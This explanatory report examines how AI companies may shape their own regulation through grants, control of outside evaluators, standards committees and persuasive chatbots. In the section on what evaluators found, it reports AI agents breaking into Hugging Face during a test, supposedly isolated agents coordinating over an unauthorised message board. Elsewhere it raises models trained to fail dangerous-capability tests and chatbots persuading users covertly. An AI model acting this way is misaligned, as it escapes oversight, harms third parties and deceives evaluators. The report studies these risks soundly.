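The money may have changed what the nonprofits said, or companies may have chosen groups that already agreed with them about an upcoming rule and helped them speak. Even in the second case, the grants can mislead an agency. Suppose one independent charity would have opposed a rule, but a company's grants enable four more to submit their own sincere objections. An official who doesn't know about the grants will think opposition is much broader than if only the first charity had written in.

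Agencies seemed to pay more attention to a company when its recent grantee had also commented. Their discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's wording and more likely to cite the company by name. But Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 rules, in which agencies often cited comments in order to reject them, and about two-thirds of citations came with no change to the binding text.

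Bertrand and colleagues' data end before today's AI developers had much to do with federal rules, and the evidence on AI funding is less rigorous. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies influence academics through endowed professorships and research grants. Others pointed to computing power, which university researchers need and often can't afford. One stressed that a company can promote academics who already hold views it favors, without having to change anyone's mind.

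In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of AI professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This finding doesn't show whether the money affected the research, and a professor who takes a company's money may still publish damaging findings about it. Governments have often been slow to offer alternative funding.

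Think tanks have similar ties. By 2017 the New America Foundation had received more than $21 million from Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. That year it parted with a team of researchers soon after the team's leader praised a European fine against Google. The foundation denied that Google was involved and blamed the leader's conduct towards colleagues. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Google played a part, but other researchers it funds could still conclude that criticising it is risky.

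### Safety donors and their fellows

Critics make the same complaint about people who want stricter rules. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long funded research on catastrophic risks from AI. In 2023 Politico reported that it was also funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI specialists working in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics thought these specialists would steer officials towards speculative dangers and towards rules that suited leading developers. Horizon said its specialists were not there to promote any particular policy.

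This funding works by the same mechanism as regulatory capture, since a donor supplies scarce expertise and officials may adopt the donor's priorities along with it. It isn't regulatory capture in the usual sense because the donor is a philanthropist, not an industry. But Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so the line between philanthropy and industry is less clear. Technology companies have paid for fellows too. Politico found later in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others were helping to fund a group of AI fellows in the Senate.

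Research on capture is also open to influence from funders. In Wei and colleagues' study, the lead author was a policy fellow at RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, according to Politico. The study states its methods and limits clearly, and this connection is no reason to reject it. Industry-funded work should be judged by the same standard, on its evidence as well as its funder.

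### Telling learning from capture

Officials need technical help from industry because few people understand frontier models and most of those who do work for developers. An agency that refused to hire or consult these people would write rules that didn't work. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who particularly valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. Staff in those offices may have learned that such proposals were unworkable, or they may have come to see the problem as companies do.

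An official who has learned how AI systems work should sometimes conclude that a rule is too weak, because company engineers know about dangers as well as costs. If years of advice from developers only ever persuade an agency to relax its rules, the agency is probably hearing only a selection of what they know. Agencies could also test the advice by giving the same data to experts with no financial tie to the company and seeing whether they reach the same conclusion. That is difficult in AI because even outside evaluators often depend on developers for access to their models.

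Researchers can copy study designs that worked elsewhere. They could check whether a think tank's position on AI rules moves towards a donor's after a grant, as Bertrand and colleagues did with nonprofits. They could also follow an agency's decisions after an official with ties to one developer leaves. If the agency keeps its approach under a successor without those ties, the approach is more likely to have come from the official's knowledge than from loyalty to the developer.

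Forecasts are easier to check than motives. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. If companies tell legislators beforehand what the audits will cost, comparing those estimates with the actual bills will show how accurate they were. An honest company may get one estimate wrong, but if the industry's estimates are nearly always too high, its advice has been leading officials to overestimate the cost of regulation.

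## Who controls the tests that AI companies must pass?

A law may require an AI model to be safe, but somebody has to decide what "safe" means, run a test and report the result. Suppose a law bans the release of any model that can complete more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model has a 10% chance of completing each task per attempt. If the testers give it one attempt per task, it completes about 10% of them and the company can release it. If they give it ten independent attempts per task, it completes 1 − 0.9¹⁰ of them, or about 65%, and the company can't. Ten attempts is the more realistic test, because a real hacker would keep trying. But few legislators and hardly any voters would notice a dispute over the number of attempts.

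A company can influence details like this very cheaply and without changing the law. Releasing a new model may be worth billions of dollars to its developer (V), while the cost of influence (C) may be little more than the salaries of a few engineers who attend the meetings where officials choose the testing method.

### How a company can shape the result

Developers often decide which dangers to test for and how much danger is too much. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but lets them set those thresholds themselves. The EU's code of practice also lets developers define the level of risk they will accept. One reason to let developers decide is that they know more about their systems than regulators do, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on evidence-backed arguments that a system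 is safe enough. But the paper also says that regulators who don't have to work out what counts as safe may rely on industry and build up less expertise of their own.

Legislators can write a threshold into the law instead, but companies may get around it. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, unless the developer can show that its model doesn't pose the risks in question. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways to avoid the Act, cites research that calls such thresholds gameable. A developer might stay below the limit by training a model less and letting it compute for longer when it answers.

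A company can also limit what outsiders see. Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo is an evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It argues that testing the final version could not have caught problems like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a professional interest in wider access, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

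The time allowed for testing also matters. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given outside evaluators early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates, but early versions help only if evaluators have enough time to study them.

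### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. In October Anthropic let in six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and gave them desks and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

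| Evaluator | Access | What it publishes | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Its own risk assessments | Any non-public information, in METR's November assessment |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, on agreed questions | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
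| METR at OpenAI | Records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | A review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of METR, one of its evaluators, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that its other evaluators, which include the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, but the company can ask them to delay publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

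An AI company's right to redact an outside report can matter more than its lack of a veto over publication. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. METR published a week after the work ended, so Anthropic's review caused little delay. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

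Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and perhaps a good one on safety grounds, but outsiders can't check it. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing material. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The MPs knew to ask because Anthropic had let METR say that the company had removed important evidence.

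Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes permission to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential. However, OpenAI's terms are stricter about conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement from Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

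Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors but has not kept Altman's promise.

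### How independent is an unpaid evaluator?

METR has avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. According to its information page, it is funded by donations, refuses money from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free computing from the companies, provided as tokens (the units in which developers charge for the use of their models).

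In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. It has also shared a research centre with employees of some of those companies. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors, if applied to METR, would probably force it to step aside. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and that it has to compete with AI companies for staff.

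These ties don't show that METR has softened a finding. METR probably depends most on access, which an evaluator of frontier models needs as much as money. A company that disliked one report could choose not to invite METR back, and would save money by doing so. Commercial interests can also complicate the relationship, as they do with Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks much like a contractor's.

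### When issuers paid for their own credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and US rules gave their ratings legal force. Many banks, insurers and pension funds could buy only highly rated bonds, or could hold less capital against highly rated bonds than against others. Until about 1970 the agencies sold their ratings to investors. They then began to charge issuers, the companies and banks whose bonds they rated.

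In the 2000s Wall Street banks bundled home loans into securities, and they needed the top rating, AAA, to sell most of them widely. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous, or adjust a bundle until it just passed an agency's model. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash of 2008, found that one agency, Moody's, gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Of those it rated AAA in 2006, 83% later lost that rating.

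Payment wasn't the only reason for these failures. The agencies' models greatly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and many investors made the same mistake with their own money. An older case isolates the effect of payment better. Moody's began charging corporate bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's began in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's on average while investors were paying it, but the difference disappeared once it charged issuers too.

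The rating agencies had charged issuers for three decades before the mortgage ratings collapsed, so payment by the customer doesn't always lead to disaster. An agency with thousands of customers loses little by offending one of them, and inaccurate ratings of ordinary bonds eventually damage its reputation. Mortgage securities were newer and harder to judge, and a few large banks brought in much of the business. Evaluators of frontier AI assess a product that is newer still, and they have even fewer companies to work with.

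### What happened when Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test another system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

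Researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In one, 240 plants went on hiring and paying auditors as before. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

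Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (mostly soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants audited under the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from accurate reports.

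Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period. They reported more truthfully when the researchers assigned them to a plant than when a plant hired them, so incompetence can't explain the false reports. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The experiment also depended on a regulator that could punish a plant for a bad result.

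METR's work at Anthropic has some of these features. Donors rather than Anthropic pay METR's staff, much as the central pool paid Gujarat's auditors. But Anthropic chose its evaluator, and nobody else can repeat the analysis while the most informative evidence remains secret, whereas an engineer in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again with another instrument.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because outside scientists can then judge the evaluators, and companies will find it harder to benefit from hiring overly friendly ones. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the paper in a personal capacity, six weeks before METR published its heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

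### The dispute over FrontierMath

Secret funding can damage trust in a test even if nobody cheats. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems kept unpublished so AI models could not learn the answers in training. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project.

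OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, along with their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time o3 was announced, and admitted it should have pushed harder to tell its contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Epoch said it was preparing another set whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

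The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This was not the model OpenAI had tested in December, it probably used less computing power, and Epoch was using a newer version of the problem set. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had exaggerated, as some people concluded. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. Nobody would have needed to rely on a verbal promise if the funding had been public from the start and OpenAI had never held the solutions.

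FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, and no law required OpenAI to take it. If it had been a legally required test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI would have had an incentive to score low instead of high, and a company that knew the questions might train its model to fail them.

### Government testing institutes

Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by testing models themselves. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States created its own AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

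Both institutes have relied mainly on companies' consent because no statute gave them a general power to demand access to models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took the 2024 agreements as a sign that industry had persuaded the US government to follow its lead. The government may instead have signed them because it had no legal power to require access, and testing by agreement would at least teach its staff something.

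Government testers don't necessarily tell the public more than private ones. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites a report that the British institute often did not disclose its results, or whether companies had acted on them, for reasons of security and intellectual property. Those reasons can be valid, since a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals, but secrecy also protects a company that ignored a warning.

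Politicians can also put pressure on government testers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) cites the change to CAISI as evidence that a government's aims won't always be consistent with safety. It also warns that officials could use safety testing as cover for surveillance or to punish companies that have fallen out of favour, a danger it thinks few proposals for AI oversight address. A company may therefore limit a government's access for reasons other than hiding its faults.

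The institutes and private evaluators also depend on one another. The British institute helps fund METR, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the European Commission. This gives METR some funding from outside the industry, but the companies still control the models.

### Who writes Europe's technical standards

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a number. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, develop the technical standards that fill in such details. A company that follows a standard the Commission has approved is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. It can try to prove compliance another way, but following the standard is usually easier and safer.

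Suppose that, under a draft standard, a system for sorting job applications may wrongly reject no more than 2% of qualified people. A company's engineer proposes that developers instead choose their own measure of accuracy and document the result. Both versions could fit the words of the Act, but only the 2% limit would keep a bad system off the market. The engineer could still have honest reasons for the proposal, since one limit may not suit every kind of job.

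*Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 people it identified on the committee writing the AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Most of the work is unpaid, so a charity may struggle to send anyone, while a large company can send several engineers. A count of seats doesn't show who won each argument, though. National standards bodies vote on the final text, and the Commission can refuse to recognise it. The committee would also produce worse standards without people who build AI systems.

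General-purpose models mainly follow the code of practice instead. It calls for independent outside evaluators to test the models that pose the greatest risks, but it makes exceptions, including for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator after looking for one. How much that exception matters will depend on how thorough a search the AI Office requires.

### Can safety work be a way to avoid regulation?

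Yew and Judge argue that techniques companies present as protecting the public can also protect the companies from the law. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Lobbying is the usual way to change a law, but Yew and Judge think companies can use technology both to avoid laws and to change them.

Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. If a messaging company can't read its users' messages, it doesn't have to hand them to the police or decide which to remove. Synthetic data, which a computer generates to replace records about real people, may fall outside privacy law. In comments on the draft AI Act, Google said its use of privacy-enhancing technologies would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets. Users may gain real privacy in such cases, even as regulators become less able to see what the company is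 doing.

Yew and Judge argue that safety tests help companies influence future laws. Developers promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. They describe the tests as rigorous, which suggests that voluntary promises are enough, but they also describe the science of testing as young, which suggests that binding rules would be premature. Governments and universities then help improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more credible. In 2024 Amodei cited the immaturity of this science as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge compare the result to credit ratings, where the agencies had reason to please the banks that paid them.

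They don't argue that the techniques fail, and a company can believe in its safety tests while using them to fend off a law. But they show only how safety work could prevent regulation, not that it has. Anthropic, for example, did not oppose all legislation, since Amodei judged that the benefits of California's amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs.

The science of testing AI models is also young. Cotra says that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. She concludes that companies and evaluators should publish far more evidence. When a company says it is too early for rules, people have more reason to suspect its motives if it also opposes disclosing the evidence needed to write better ones. Legislators can act before the science is settled, as Illinois did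 when it made audits compulsory.

### What evaluators have found with permission

The best reply to these criticisms is that evaluators working with companies' consent have found important things. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR investigate. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack was already public, but outsiders could not have worked out these details from the damage without OpenAI's records and people who knew how to interpret them.

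METR's access to Anthropic also revealed a difference between the company's public and private statements. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but it gave the impression that the figure was further from two than Anthropic's evidence suggested.

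The factor mattered because Anthropic uses the pace of its research as an early warning of danger. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the warning threshold. NPR reports that METR's findings led some people in the field to call for new regulation. METR's willingness to publish these findings suggests that it does not exist only to reassure the public.

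A regulator might also have been able to make these discoveries. Few government agencies have METR's expertise, but they can hire experts. An official who arrived with a legal order might have met lawyers instead of helpful engineers, but bank supervisors have long worked inside banks under laws that give them a right to be there. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees to check Boeing's aircraft, and those employees did not always tell the agency what they knew.

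These findings have not yet hurt a company much. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so its review gave the company no reason to withdraw a model. An evaluator would be in a harder position if it wanted to report that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to release, while the developer still controlled the evidence and could end the evaluator's access.

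## Can AI models do the persuading, and do they favour their makers?

An AI company's models could influence regulation in three ways. The company could use them to argue its case to voters or officials. Its chatbot could treat the company leniently when people ask about it, even if nobody had told it to. Or officials could use the models to summarise evidence and draft rules, and so adopt whatever leanings the models have. In the first case, the company has to pay to reach people who haven't asked to hear its argument. In the second, users come to the chatbot by themselves, and in the third, governments pay the company for access.

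### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can persuade people better than skilled human debaters can. In three of the four experiments, paid online participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

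The human persuaders were experienced debaters and canvassers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

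| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI beat every group. Of the people who started out against a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. The coached debaters' improvement was small enough to be chance, even though they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point.

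Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's views moved.

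Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. This should worry regulators more than the AI's lead over debaters, because a company could win an argument with false claims that nobody has time to check.

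The experiments may exaggerate the AI's advantage over a professional lobbyist. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop human debaters from using AI-written text, so the debaters had to type every message during the conversation. A lobbyist can send a prepared 40-page brief. Lobbyists also know many of the people they are trying to persuade, whereas everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger.

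In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. The AI competed against canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also persuade people to take political action, such as signing a petition. A company could use models this way to get thousands of people to send an agency sincere objections about a subject they had not thought about the day before.

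But talking to an AI doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT or with another person did not change how much they gave. More money was at stake than in the Save the Children test, and the AI's role was to advise, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed theirs to get a donation.

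### Getting people to listen

In most persuasion experiments, people have agreed to hear an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third also had an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21.

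Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. That is a fair conclusion about a campaign that has to find its own audience, but it is less reassuring about a company whose chatbot already has an enormous one. Suppose that 50 million voters use a chatbot and a hidden instruction changes the minds of one in a hundred on some policy. The company would have changed 500,000 people's minds without paying to reach them. But it would be taking a serious risk, since any employee who knew of the instruction could expose it. It might also gain little from changing people's opinions on an issue that doesn't decide their vote.

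Campaigns struggle to start conversations with voters who are free to ignore them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterms that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of whom replied. He also notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost heavily. The election result is weak evidence, because Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and watching an ad is different from having a conversation. The reply rate is stronger evidence, although it comes from a single campaign.

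Simon (2026) similarly argues, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that AI's lead over professionals in the lab extends to the wider world, but also thinks that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain rated political outreach as less acceptable, and as more of a threat to their freedom, when it aimed to persuade them.

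The effects also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier British study, found that 36 to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A company might therefore shift opinion for a vote next week, but it would have to keep repeating the conversations to maintain that shift while an agency spent three years writing a rule.

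A company's opponents can use AI too. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a model small enough to run on a laptop to persuade about as well as much larger ones, though they tested it mostly on simulated listeners. If a consumer group can produce arguments as good as a developer's for almost nothing, the developer loses some of the advantage it had from being able to afford expensive staff.

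Even with equal access, developers would keep some of their power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds the most persuasive models can decide which positions those models argue for. A developer could, for example, make its model write a strong case against compulsory audits and a weak one for them. Campaigners would have to notice this before they could switch to a rival's model or an open one.

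### What a changed mind costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. At that rate, 100 conversations persuade 13 people, so the estimate implies a cost of roughly $6.20 to $9.60 per conversation. Running the model costs a few cents of that at most, and nearly all the rest is spent on getting the person's attention.

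Newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the test on the same immigration policy with four models available in August 2025. On average, the models raised support by 20.3 points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. When the models argued against a higher minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign ad. Anthropic's model was the most persuasive on both issues.

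If a conversation still costs $6.20 to $9.60 but persuades 20.3 people in 100, the price of a persuaded voter falls to between $31 and $47, less than half the conventional price. Accounting for fading raises the price again, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 15% of the effect was left after ten months.

| | Chatbot | Conventional campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate, 2025 | $48–74 | $100 |
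| With the larger effect of newer models | $31–47 | $100 |
| Per person still persuaded ten months later | About $210–320 | Unknown |

The estimates in the lower two rows are rough. They combine studies from different countries on different policies, and they assume that getting someone to talk to a chatbot costs the same as it did in 2025.

The number of people a company can persuade at these prices is also limited by how many will talk. Suppose a company wants to move 1% of the 400,000 voters in a congressional district, or 4,000 people. At $31 to $47 each, that would cost $124,000 to $188,000, far less than AI donors have spent on a single contested primary. But if the company texts all 400,000 and 1.7% reply, it gets 6,800 conversations. Even if each is as effective as in the experiments, the company persuades about 1,400 people, roughly a third of its target, and has no more voters to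 text. The 2025 study similarly concluded that conventional persuasion was much easier to do on a large scale.

For a changed opinion to change a rule, the voter also has to care enough to tell a representative, and the representative has to act on it. So C, the price of the policy outcome, could be many times the price of changing the opinions.

### Letters and comments to officials

Officials are far fewer than voters and read letters as part of their job, so a company can get its arguments to them more cheaply than to voters. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) tried to automate part of a lobbyist's work when the technology was much weaker. He gave an OpenAI model summaries of bills in Congress and descriptions of companies, and asked it whether each bill might affect each company. The model was right 75.1% of the time. Answering "no" every time would have been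 right 70.9% of the time, and the previous version of the model was right 52.2% of the time.

The model then drafted letters to the sponsors of the relevant bills. Its first letter for a drug company supported a bill that would let the government negotiate drug prices, and asked for little in return. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would increase the company's profits and to give broader reasons for them. The new letter asked that negotiators take research and marketing costs into account, on the grounds of fair pricing. The test shows what a model could write in 2023, but not whether the letters would have worked, because Nay didn't send them.

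In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner emailed more than 30,000 letters to about 7,000 US state legislators on subjects such as guns, health and education. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to 17.3% of the students' letters and 15.4% of the AI's. So even a model that is now very dated could write letters that legislators answered almost as often as those written by people. But a reply is usually a courtesy, and the experiment did not measure whether any legislators changed their position.

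None of these experiments tested whether AI can change a regulator's mind, and the results for the public are an uncertain guide. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue beforehand and 7.0 points among those who knew less, and a specialist regulator knows far more than either group. Regulators can also take a week to check a claim, ask the other side for its view or hand the question to a colleague. But an overworked official given 37 plausible claims may not check any of them. An experiment could partly answer the question by giving officials human and AI briefs on an invented rule and comparing their decisions.

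There is better evidence of people using automated text to make support look larger than it is:

- In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, using real people's names without their consent. This was the work of marketing firms and simple software, before language models could write convincing letters.
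- In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid health programme. They made up more than half of all the comments the federal government received on it. Volunteers could not tell them from human ones any better than by guessing. Weiss told the government what he had done and withdrew them.
- In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a service that advertises its use of AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that when staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written.

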